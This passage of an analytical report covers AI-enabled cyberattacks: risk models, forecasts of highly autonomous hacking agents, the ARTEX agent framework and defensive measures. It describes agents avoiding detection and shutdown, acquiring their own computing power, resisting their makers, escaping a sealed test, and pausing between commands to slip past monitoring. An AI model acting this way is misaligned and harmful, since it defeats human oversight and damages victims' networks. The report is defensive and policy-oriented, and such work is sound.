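The models also treat each tactic as a complete success or a complete failure, but a gang might encrypt half of a company's computers and still get paid. They have no factor for an AI that links the stages together, which Guru and colleagues considered the mark of the most dangerous attackers. Experts can include its effects in the other numbers, but only if they think of them.

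### Benchmarks that AI has overtaken

The two benchmarks were a weakness of the risk models even in 2025. Neither tests phishing or negotiation, so Murray and colleagues used Cybench's cryptography puzzles as an indicator of how well AI would help a gang extort a ransom. The experts found it hard to see how the puzzles related to extortion.

The method also assumes that AI models solve tasks in order of difficulty, which they don't. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex attempted the BountyBench tasks, it found five flaws, which Murray and colleagues had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. They treated this as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest tasks, which includes several that Codex failed and excludes the three hard ones it solved. If the hard tasks are the ones that matter to attackers, the conversion leaves out the most important part of the result.

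The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, has reported that Claude Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task. On that benchmark, models have now reached what Murray and colleagues described as a future level of ability. Any better model gets the same score, so Cybench can't distinguish Mythos from the Astra models, which solved AISI's hardest range. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends updating threat models regularly.

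New tests will help only for a time. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports on several replacements and quotes a warning from Stanford that models take only months to master tests "intended to be challenging for years." Each new test also requires another round of expert estimates, which can take weeks or months.

The SaferAI team invited criticism in a post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, and one reader suggested skipping most of the model and asking experts directly about the outcome. The reader thought that benchmark scores were weak evidence of what Mythos Preview would do in the world, and that experts with better information could take it into account themselves. The team agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and said it was working on adding results from cyber ranges and records of real incidents.

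*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the risk from worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves, more directly. A small group of experts estimated the damage worms would cause in 2026 if AI capable of enabling such attacks were widely available. With such AI, the median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The estimated chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled.

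The estimate for a single disaster is useful because an average can hide the risk of one. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a certain loss of $100 million have the same expected cost, but a government or an insurer would prepare for them differently. Asking experts directly for a total is also quicker, but two experts who disagree about it may not know why. With SaferAI's models, they can see whether they disagree about the number of gangs or about Lateral Movement. I think this makes the detailed models worth building even if their totals are no more accurate.

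### What such numbers are good for

The SaferAI team compares its work to nuclear safety, where American regulators published the first systematic calculation of reactor risks in 1975. Before that, engineers had relied on cautious rules without estimating how likely an accident was. The comparison fairly describes the aim, but attackers, unlike a reactor's pumps and valves, change their behaviour when defences improve. Ransomware gangs have changed their methods and prices considerably within a few years.

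Murray and colleagues leave out of their estimates how defenders adapt, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may be true, but the omission is important because AI defenders greatly reduced attackers' success in the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tests. The models also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities, without refusals or bans. Both assumptions push the estimates up. The cautious simulated experts and outdated benchmarks probably push them down, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

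Murray and colleagues currently advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They consider the models better suited to comparing risks and setting priorities, though even comparisons need care when narrowing the range of uncertainty can turn an estimated increase in risk into a decrease.

AI companies and regulators still need a way to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, where a certain test result triggers certain safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a test result how much harm the safeguards prevent. A limit on expected harm would answer that objection, but when an estimate ranges from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a company could argue that it was under almost any limit and a critic could argue that it was over.

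In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also want to base such limits on explicit probabilities. Like Murray and colleagues, they use Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which factors depend on which others and how strongly. This lets researchers replace a single estimate when better evidence arrives and recalculate the rest. For example, if an investigation revealed how often AI agents fail at Lateral Movement in real companies, that figure could replace one of the most disputed guesses.

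The method works least well for attacks that have never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Without AI, the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both zero, so multiplying them by any uplift gives zero. Someone has to estimate how many people would try, with almost no help from past attacks.

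## A scenario of fully autonomous hacking campaigns

Risk modellers have no baseline to multiply for an attack that has never happened, but they can still describe it in words and work out what it would take. In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, did this for hacking campaigns that an AI runs alone for weeks or months. Its report, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, 2026), calls such AI systems HACCAs.

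### What would count as a HACCA

A HACCA could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks over weeks to months without continuous human oversight. Ee and colleagues set the minimum skill at level 3 of RAND's five-level scale, equal to about ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to $1 million on one operation. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a shorter Just Security article based on the report, gives the 2015 theft from the US Office of Personnel Management as an example of such a campaign. Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people.

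The bar is therefore much higher than full autonomy, because a HACCA also has to be skilled and patient.

It would need offensive skills to get into networks and stay there, and operational skills to keep itself running. Ee and colleagues divide the operational side into five "core tactics":

- setting up and maintaining the machines and software it runs on
- coordinating its copies
- obtaining computing power and money
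- avoiding detection and shutdown
- adapting and improving its own abilities

Human operators could handle some of these, for example by preparing the machines in advance. But each time they step in, they risk leaving traces that identify them, so even a cautious spy agency has a reason to let the agent work alone.

An AI agent is harder to hide than ordinary malware. A large downloadable model takes up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, around 100,000 times as much as the WannaCry worm, and needs powerful chips to run. An agent inside a victim's network must either use a smaller model or stay in contact with a model outside the network.

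### The forecast and how quickly it aged

Ee and colleagues base their forecast on time horizons, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Ee and colleagues assume that a HACCA needs a horizon of one working month, or about 192 hours, and extend two past trends until they reach that length.

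The first two rows below are their forecasts. The other two repeat the calculation with faster doubling times, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives for the period since late 2024.

| Trend | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, original | 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| Hacking tasks, original | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
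| Software tasks, faster | 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 4.2 months | Late summer 2027 |
| Hacking tasks, faster | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |

In the first row, for example, 192 hours is about 29 times the starting horizon, so reaching it takes 4.9 doublings, or 34 months. The faster rates come from horizons at 80% reliability, so applying them to 50% horizons is only a rough check.

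It isn't clear which rate to use. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still finds a doubling time of about seven months when it includes models back to 2019. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster hacking trend. AISI can no longer measure the best models well because the longest task in its set would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Similarly, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that month-old forecasts about software "already feel much too conservative".

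HACCAs may also arrive later than the table suggests, partly because it assumes 50% reliability. At 80%, the starting horizon for software tasks falls from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes, which adds about 20 months at the original rate. Some steps in a campaign give an attacker only one chance, because a failure alerts the victim. In others, such as developing an exploit, the attacker can easily try again, so a model that usually fails can still be useful.

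The other reason is that a time horizon measures how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent can keep going. An agent that does a month of human work in a day hasn't shown that it can stay hidden for a month. The tests don't cover long-term secrecy or coordination between many agents. If a HACCA needs all these skills, it won't be possible until the last one develops. Ee and colleagues make this point and call their dates a "suggestive sketch".

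### Who would build them, and how they would spread

Ee and colleagues expect the United States and China to be the first to have fully autonomous hacking systems, because early ones would cost tens of millions of dollars and require the best AI models. Even leading intelligence agencies can't train such models themselves, so they would have to work with AI companies in their own country or steal a model from a rival.

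The main attraction of autonomous campaigns is saving skilled labour. An intelligence service currently needs experts to maintain each secret foothold in a foreign network, sometimes for years. With cheap agents, it could keep more footholds and risk losing some. Just Security cites research on the war in Ukraine, where Russian cyber operations became cruder within weeks of the invasion as the attackers used up what they had prepared.

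Ee and colleagues expect HACCAs to make espionage and sabotage easier, but not to make coercive threats much more effective, because a state that proves it can switch off a rival's power grid also shows the rival where to look for the intruder.

Governments might still decide against HACCAs because the systems could be unreliable, rivals might have their own within months, and separate tools under human control might do most of the same work. Contractors and criminals would have fewer reasons for caution. Criminals can also get hold of legitimate security testing tools. Mandiant found Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, in 28% of the intrusions it investigated in 2021.

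In an illustrative timeline, Russia, Iran, North Korea and perhaps organised criminals get HACCAs one to three years after the first ones appear. After three to seven years, a technically skilled individual could run one for a few thousand dollars. Lower computing costs alone probably wouldn't bring the price down that far. Ee and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given AI ability falls two- to threefold a year. Over seven years, that would reduce a $20 million cost to between about $9,000 and $156,000. The timeline therefore also depends on later users getting the software through leaks, theft or free releases.

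Parts of such systems are already spreading, and not only from states to criminals. Anyone can download the attack framework Cairn, and in 2026 a criminal assembled a working set of agents within six hours.

### Nuclear escalation and loss of control

Ee and colleagues identify two risks that they consider very uncertain but potentially catastrophic. The first is an accidental nuclear crisis. Some satellites and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on a conventional system could also disrupt nuclear command. The victim might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike and have little time to check, since a Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States. HACCAs would raise this risk by making attacks on military systems more frequent and their side effects harder to predict.

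The second risk is that operators permanently lose control of a HACCA. This could happen if its goals differ from theirs, an enemy hijacks it, or several agents interact in unplanned ways. Ee and colleagues think this is unlikely with early systems, because a rogue agent would have to pay for its own computing, keep pursuing the same goals and resist its makers' attempts to shut it down. They add that even if an agent managed all this, constant pressure from the authorities might keep such agents to a small nuisance.

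In a fictional example set in 2029, American intelligence officers test a HACCA in a sealed environment. It finds an unexpected flaw, escapes into a classified network and appears on the public internet months later. The OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face four months after the report came out. Hugging Face removed that agent within days, whereas the fictional one spreads and survives on its own.

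Ee and colleagues recommend that governments track HACCAs, help poorly funded utilities and hospitals defend themselves, and tighten access to powerful models and computing. States that deploy HACCAs should require high-level approval for risky operations and keep the agents away from nuclear command systems.

### How much of the scenario has happened

| Element | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
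| AI does most of the hands-on work | Observed in many real intrusions |
| AI gets in and moves through a network without human decisions | Observed at Hugging Face |
| An agent escapes from a test | Observed at OpenAI |
| An agent finds its own computing power | Symantec caught one trying, in a honeypot |
| An agent takes over a hardened network | Only in tests, without active defenders |
| An agent earns enough to keep itself running | Not in the cases above |
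| An agent stays hidden for months | Not in the cases above |

The last row matters most because a HACCA would sustain a campaign for longer than the agents that attackers already use. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and one of the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman studied lasted 12 days. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts less than four weeks after the first confirmed attack, although other teams may have stayed in some of the networks.

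The absence of a longer case is weak evidence that agents can't run one. Investigators are least likely to find successful secret campaigns, and there has hardly been enough time for one to come to light. The human-run SolarWinds espionage operation lasted between 9 and 15 months. If an agent had started a campaign of that length when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would still be running.

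The agents that investigators have caught were careless, but their operators mostly wanted speed. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if a spy agency told it to act once a week. AISI's ranges don't test this either, because agents there try to finish within hours or days, not to stay unnoticed afterwards.

### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

Other forecasters covered the whole cyber threat from AI instead of one kind of attacker. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, gives its judgements in fixed terms such as "remote chance", "unlikely", "realistic possibility", "highly likely" and "almost certainly". Each term stands for a range of probabilities, so readers can tell how sure the analysts are.

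Several of the forecasts appear accurate so far. The NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, none of which used a new kind of weakness. It also judged that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit flaws that already have a fix, as exploit_agent now does.

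These forecasts were fairly hard to get wrong, though. In January 2024, the NCSC had already assessed that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. Neither forecast specified the size of the increase, so almost any increase would fit, and it is hard to show how much of an increase AI caused.

The NCSC made a riskier forecast when it called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said that skilled people would need to stay involved. The Hugging Face intrusion came 14 months later. It used previously unknown flaws and covered several ATT&CK tactics, so it is hard to deny that it was advanced, although nobody had intended it as an attack. One such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But the NCSC's reason, that the work would still need skilled people, no longer holds.

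The NCSC also wrote that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. That forecast looks too narrow after a year in which an extortionist's agents did about two weeks of expert work in under 10 hours, though states may still get more out of AI than criminals do.

### Three scenarios from the University of Agder

In *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks* (2026), Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti of the University of Agder in Norway describe three possible futures instead of predicting the most likely one. To write these scenarios, they reviewed 18 studies and looked for early signs of change and for unlikely events with severe effects. They then asked four AI researchers how plausible each scenario was.

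| Scenario | The four interviewees' ratings | The study's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled criminals rent AI tools for ransomware attacks | High, High, High, High | High |
| A state group combines AI with quantum computers to break encryption | High, Medium, Low, Low | Medium |
| A crime syndicate releases a self-directed AI that attacks worldwide | Low, Medium, Medium, Medium | Low |

The second and third scenarios have the same average rating if High counts as 3, Medium as 2 and Low as 1. Helgeland and colleagues still rank the quantum scenario higher, although two of the four interviewees thought it was the less likely of the two. None of the interviewees worked mainly on network intrusions, and the researchers recommend adding specialists in malware and digital forensics.

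Only the AI part of the ransomware scenario was new, because criminals have rented ransomware from groups such as LockBit for years. Since then, the NCSC has linked the rise in attacks to free hacking frameworks and cheap models, which give unskilled attackers much the same help. The 2026 intrusions described above provide no evidence for the quantum scenario.

The autonomous scenario has come closer faster than Helgeland and colleagues expected. Their study, presented in June 2026, placed it in the far future. The Hugging Face intrusion in July was the kind of complex, end-to-end operation they had called unlikely, although it wasn't a worldwide campaign by a system that keeps learning. The source they cite for calling such operations unlikely dates from 2023. Reviews of published research tend to lag in this way, which is a serious weakness when AI abilities double within months.

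Helgeland and colleagues sorted attacks into four categories by the attacker's skill and the sophistication of the AI tool. Two of their scenarios combine high skill with sophisticated AI, but none combines high skill with simple AI. The Binance theft, the costliest of the 2026 attacks described here, probably belongs in that last category.

### Do vivid scenarios mislead planners?

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it easier to imagine but is one more thing that has to come true. Suppose each of the five core tactics has an 80% chance of being within an AI agent's reach by 2030. If these chances are independent, the chance of all five is only 33%. In practice it would be higher, since a better model would probably help with all of them. One of the Agder interviewees brought up *Terminator* on hearing the autonomous scenario. Planners who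 have the 2029 escape story in mind may prepare for it and neglect duller problems.

Using several scenarios reduces this danger, and so does letting the attacker respond. *Red Kraken* describes a war game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran with members of Congress in July 2026. The members defended American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past operations played China. When they protected the main transport hubs, the agent instead targeted the logistics software that the hubs depend on, a move that a written scenario could easily have missed.

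However, the rules favoured this result. Each side spread tokens over ten targets, and the attacker won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than the defender. If both sides have 50 tokens and the defender puts five on each target, an attacker who moves second can win six targets by putting eight tokens on each. The game was better at showing where defenders had left gaps than how likely China is to attack them.

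A second objection is that thousands of ordinary attackers should worry planners more than a few brilliant ones. According to figures that Ee and colleagues collected, human attackers typically take about four days from break-in to ransomware, so criminals don't need an agent that can work for months.

Rare attacks can still account for most of the losses. The $6.3 billion stolen from Binance equals the harm from almost 8,000 successful ransomware attacks, using Murray and colleagues' estimate of $0.8 million per attack. This is a good reason to prepare for skilled attackers, but a weaker reason to prepare for autonomous ones, because people spent months planning the theft.

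Ee and colleagues also answer the objection, as they expect expert skills to spread to ordinary criminals. If they are right, planners won't have to choose between the two groups for long. Much of what Ee and colleagues recommend, such as helping hospitals and utilities with basic security, would be worthwhile even if no HACCA ever appeared. Rules for states that deploy HACCAs would be much less useful in that case, but governments would need years to agree on them, so work on the rules can't wait until the first months-long campaign is discovered.

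## Hardening networks and detecting AI-run intrusions

By autumn 2026, many organisations needed better basic security against ARTEX, a free hacking program that runs on AI agents. On 30 October, Mandiant and Google Threat Intelligence Group published guidance on ARTEX and similar tools after a series of highly automated intrusions.

### How ARTEX works and who uses it

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security testing. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and a planning agent divides the objective into tasks. Other agents carry out the tasks with security tools, and the program keeps a shared record of what they find. ARTEX is a scaffold without its own AI model, so the operator has to connect one. Attackers mostly choose cheap Chinese models, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview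 of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

Attackers have used ARTEX since at least August. The FBI reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another campaign hit customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup and gave the attackers access to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain.

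The developer took ARTEX down on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels on the open internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that some belong to researchers and authorised testers. The count also misses panels behind a firewall. It is therefore a poor estimate of how many attackers use ARTEX, but the new panels show that the program kept spreading after the removal.

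Most ARTEX attacks seem to be AI-operated. ThreatRoundup, summarising a second FBI notice from December, reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the agents. Talos says it has seen frameworks of this kind automate the whole attack chain, but it also lists autonomous lateral movement and data theft among their likely future capabilities, so the full automation it has seen may end soon after Initial Access. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used ARTEX, including the espionage group Salt Typhoon, and says ARTEX sped up work they were already doing.

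### Measures for each tactic

*Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, an article from the security testing company TrustedSec, describes two of the examples in the October guidance, in which agents worked fast but were easy to detect for anyone who was looking. In one, the agents rapidly checked what they were allowed to do in a victim's cloud account. In the other, they left hundreds of log entries while trying to take control of a web server.

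A month later, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) referred readers to that guidance and gave its own short list of measures. By then, CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. The table groups the alert's main measures by the tactic they interrupt. It also includes running security software on every machine, which the FBI's account supports, and keeping backups, though the alert recommends neither.

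| Tactic | Measures | Evidence that they work against AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Take systems off the internet where possible, install security updates | Judgement |
| Credential Access | Use logins that phishing can't capture, remove outdated login methods | Judgement |
| Privilege Escalation | Give each account and program only the permissions it needs | Judgement |
| Lateral Movement | Divide the network into separate parts | Judgement |
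| Lateral Movement | Run security software on every machine | Seen to work in real attacks |
| Exfiltration | Watch for unusual outgoing traffic | Judgement |
| Impact | Keep backups that an intruder can't change | Judgement |
| Most tactics | Collect logs in one protected place, look for bursts of activity | Simulations show that good monitoring helps |

"Judgement" here means that experts have good reasons for the advice but haven't published figures on how much it reduces agents' success rate. Most of these measures are old, but CISA argues that they still apply because the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques or the flaws they exploit. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and systemic failures, though those intrusions predate ARTEX.

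The FBI warns that ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old employee applications. TrustedSec explains that these used to be fairly safe because studying one company's custom software took attackers a long time and gave them a method that worked only once. Attackers preferred flaws in products that thousands of companies use. Agents can study custom software with little effort, so a company needs a complete list of its systems on the internet. It also has to test the programs it wrote itself, because no vendor will issue patches for them.

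Limiting permissions matters more when the attacker is fast. The FBI describes agents taking less than a second to check what a stolen cloud key could do. The victim has no time to remove unnecessary permissions after the theft, so it has to remove them beforehand. For example, if the account behind a parcel-tracking page can read only parcel data, an agent that steals its password can't use it to read anything else.

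Security software on individual machines is one of the few defenses supported by direct evidence from real attacks. In the FBI's account, it blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the servers that manage a network's user accounts. It may not stop better models, since it failed to stop either Astra model on Zero Energy. It also protects only the machines that have it. Attackers used ARTEX to list the Windows machines that lacked one popular security product, and a company can make the same list to find its unprotected machines before attackers do.

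Backups let a company recover encrypted or deleted files, but they can't undo a theft. At least one copy should be out of reach of the company's ordinary administrator accounts, because an intruder who takes over those accounts could otherwise delete the backups too. Intruders can also get in through the backup provider, as the ConnectWise case shows. If an agent has altered records, as in the Spanish breach, the company needs to restore a copy from before the intrusion, so it has to keep several old ones.

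### An attack that starts after work

The timeline below uses the three hours from the FBI's fastest cases and the 10 hours from the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated. The other times are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19:00 | Agents start work on an exposed web portal |
| 19:30 | Their scanning sets off a first alert |
| 22:00 | They have administrator access |
| 05:00 | They finish copying data and leave a ransom demand |
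| 09:00 | The security team arrives and reads the first alert |

An alert flagged the attack within half an hour, but the attack succeeded because nobody on this team read the alert for 13.5 hours. Even if someone on call had taken 90 minutes to wake up, investigate and disconnect the portal, the attack would have ended at 21:00, an hour before the agents got administrator access.

Attacks can often begin and end while nobody is at work, even if attackers don't plan around office hours. If a team works from 9 to 5 on weekdays and attacks start at random times, this would happen in 67% of three-hour attacks and 46% of 10-hour attacks, but never in a two-week attack. Attackers can also choose when to start, and one who starts at 19:00 on a Friday has 62 hours before anyone returns.

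Some of this acceleration is unrelated to AI. Some criminals break into a network and then hand their access to another group. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites a Mandiant finding that the median time before this handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group had begun to prepare the second group's malware in advance. Even without AI, such attacks move too fast for defenders who read alerts the next morning.

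### Automatic containment and the cost of false alarms

Containment means limiting an intruder before anyone fully understands what has happened, for example by disconnecting a machine, suspending an account or cancelling a key. Talos warns that attack frameworks can be too fast for people to identify, assess and stop. In a December notice, the FBI told defenders to automate their response, according to *FBI details ARTEX indicators and AI defense advice* (Ferris, 2026). In its alert, CISA recommends naming in advance the people who may take containment steps that the organisation has already approved and tested, but it doesn't call for automation.

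Automatic containment is difficult because normal activity often looks odd and real intrusions are rare. If a company has 5,000 accounts and a detector wrongly suspends 0.1% of them each day, it makes five mistakes a day, or about 1,800 a year. At $200 of lost work each, these mistakes cost about $365,000 a year. At Murray and colleagues' estimate of $0.8 million per attack, preventing one successful ransomware attack every two years would save about $400,000 a year, so the detector would barely pay for itself. If it made a hundredth as many mistakes, they would cost less than $4,000 a year, but it would still wrongly suspend about 36 accounts for every attack it stopped.

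The harm from a mistake also depends on the action. Suspending one employee's account for 20 minutes is a nuisance, while disconnecting a hospital's patient records could put lives at risk. A sensible approach is to automate the steps that do little harm and are easy to reverse, and to have a person on call for the rest. If every step were automated, an attacker could deliberately set off alarms so that the company's own defences shut down its systems.

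NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that an AI agent's mistakes do more harm to defenders. If a defender's agent crashes a server, it causes the kind of outage it was meant to prevent, while an attacker whose agent does the same can move on to another victim.

The AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* worked on small simulated networks, so their results are a poor guide to how many false alarms they would raise in a company with thousands of employees who behave unpredictably.

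### More patches and less time to install them

Systems like exploit_agent can turn a new patch into an attack, which leaves defenders less time to install the patch. AI also helps researchers find more flaws, so there are more patches to install. Microsoft's October 2026 updates fixed more than 1,400 flaws. The workload grows more slowly than the number of flaws because one update can fix many of them. But companies still have to test updates with their own software, restart machines, and do the same for every other supplier's updates.

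NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* attributes part of the problem to "technical debt", the backlog that builds up when organisations choose short-term gains over resilient products. Skilled people can now use AI to exploit that backlog quickly and at scale.

Companies were already falling behind on patching. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites figures from Verizon's 2026 report for the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, and the median time to patch had risen from 32 to 43 days. In the BeyondTrust case, six groups of attackers were exploiting a flaw within a week of its publication.

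Heaton also quotes an estimate from the security company Checkmarx that attackers now exploit a typical flaw within two days of disclosure. VulnCheck's median is 80 days, so the two companies are probably measuring different things. Both figures are compatible with attackers exploiting some flaws within days and most flaws never, which is what matters for planning.

### Choosing what to fix first

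Many organisations decide what to patch by a severity score from 0 to 10, which describes how bad a flaw could be in general. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to patch high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, bases the deadlines on four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
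- Can they automate the attack?
- Does it give them full or only partial control?

The deadlines are three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next planned upgrade, according to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, an article in the Taiwanese technology magazine iThome. An exploited flaw on an internet-facing system gets three days if attackers can automate the attack or gain full control. Weekends count. In this invented example, the new rule reverses the order that severity scores would give:

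| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Reachable from the internet | No | Yes |
| Attackers already exploit it | No | Yes |
| Attack can be automatic | Yes | Yes |
| Gives full control | Yes | No |
| Deadline | Longer | Three days |

The rule saves a lot of work. Cisco Talos counted only one flaw in Microsoft's October updates that attackers had exploited, so very few of the others would have qualified for the shortest deadline. The rule's weakness is that a flaw counts as exploited only after someone has found a victim. A system like exploit_agent could create an attack from a patch within hours, before the flaw is on any list. Organisations that can patch faster should treat an internet-facing flaw as urgent if attackers could automate the attack, even if nobody has reported an attack yet.

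CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws and the speed of attacks as a reason for the directive, and its acting director encouraged everyone else to adopt similar rules, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies had 180 days, until early December 2026, to fully implement the rules. It is too early to know whether the new priorities prevent more breaches than the old ones.

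There is also little published evidence on how patching quickly affects outcomes. The Hacker News' *Agentic Attacks Arrived Over a Year Ago. Your Remediation Hasn't Caught Up* (2026) describes a hospital that cut its average time to deal with a weakness to 0.87 hours (about 52 minutes). But the figure covers only that hospital and comes from an analysis with a security vendor's own product. It shows that very fast responses are possible but doesn't measure how many attacks they prevent.

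Sometimes a system can't be patched because the manufacturer no longer supports it or because a factory can't stop production for an update. The directive then allows agencies to disable the system or take it off the internet. CISA's November alert also suggests other protections. For example, a hospital could put an old scanner on its own part of the network, let it communicate only with the computer that stores the images, and set off an alarm for any other connection. The flaw would remain, but an agent would have to get through another defence to reach it.

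### What gives agents away

Agents are often easy to notice because they work in rapid bursts. The FBI describes ARTEX sending more than 500 requests to explore a website's folders and listing over 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and machines. CISA recommends looking for such bursts and for security tools that suddenly stop working.

Repeated mistakes can also be a clue that an AI agent is running an intrusion. TrustedSec notes that an agent can put a lot of effort into a false lead or keep testing the same wrong assumption. To the victim, this can look like a long series of failed logins or requests for pages that don't exist. Ordinary scanners and broken software produce similar traces, so an alert based on errors alone would often be wrong.

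Decoys cause fewer false alarms because employees have no reason to use them. For example, a company can leave a fake password in a file and set an alarm that goes off when anyone tries it. This should work well against agents because, according to TrustedSec, they check what each password they find opens, while a cautious human might suspect a trap. Symantec's honeypot attracted an agent, but we can't tell from that how many agents would avoid one.

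Lists of attackers' addresses help less. The FBI's December notice contains 102 IP addresses, according to Ferris, while researchers found thousands of ARTEX control panels. Attackers can also change addresses or attack from a previous victim's network, as in Google's credential theft case. TrustedSec says many companies stopped blocking noisy visitors partly because addresses are shared and change constantly. It also thinks bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, made companies too tolerant of automated testing. It suggests clear rules on which systems researchers may test automatically and how fast, so that companies can slow down or block everyone else.

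### The case that agents will become harder to detect

The IAPS report *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet et al.) predicts that attacks by agents will be far harder to detect than traditional ones. This has some support, since agents vary their scripts and attackers can tell them to leave out telltale code comments.

AI agents could also easily hide their speed by pausing between commands. One agent that Dekel and Fakterman studied ran about 800 commands in 140 minutes. If it had waited 24 seconds between commands, like a typical human, the same work would have taken 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is still short enough to finish overnight.

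The total amount of an agent's activity is harder to hide than its speed. TrustedSec accepts that operators can slow down to be less noticeable, but an agent that tries hundreds of possibilities leaves hundreds of traces at any speed. An attacker can leave fewer traces by trying fewer possibilities, but this gives up part of the advantage of using an agent. Slowing down also gives defenders more time. Criminals who want quick money may therefore stay noisy while spies become quieter.

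Kraprayoon and colleagues propose "detection-in-depth", several layers of detection that make up for each other's gaps. They suggest five new mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it could help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable IDs for agents that deal with critical infrastructure | Honest agents identify themselves, so others stand out | Attackers could steal an ID |
| Honeypots designed for agents | Researchers learn how malicious agents behave | Agents may learn to recognise them |
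| AI that sorts security alerts | Staff see the serious ones sooner | It can miss attacks or be misled |
| A standard format for warnings from AI companies | Victims can act on them faster | Companies have to notice the misuse first |
| An exchange between AI and cloud companies | They can stop an attacker across several services | It can't see models that attackers run themselves |

The third mechanism already exists in some companies. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agent partly because it used AI models to sort alerts. The fourth would address a complaint about the GTG-1002 case, in which Anthropic shared technical details only with selected partners. The exchange would be of little use against ARTEX without Chinese members, because most of the models attackers connect to ARTEX come from Chinese companies. For now, the case for the five mechanisms together rests on judgement.

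### Turning a scenario into a rehearsal

An organisation can test its defences by attacking itself. ATT&CK grew out of such exercises, and the FBI's ARTEX alert is a convenient starting point because it lists what agents did at each stage of an attack.

A freight company with 300 employees might test its defenses against an ARTEX attack through a supplier portal, because it has several old portals and its competitors have been attacked this way. It would mark the tactics the attacker would need and write down what should prevent or detect each one. Then it would hire testers to carry out the steps with dummy data, fix what went wrong and repeat the test.

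| Tactic | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Testers get in through a forgotten portal without an alert | The portal is offline, so they start from a laptop inside |
| Credential Access | They find a stored password without an alert | A decoy password sets off an alert after six minutes |
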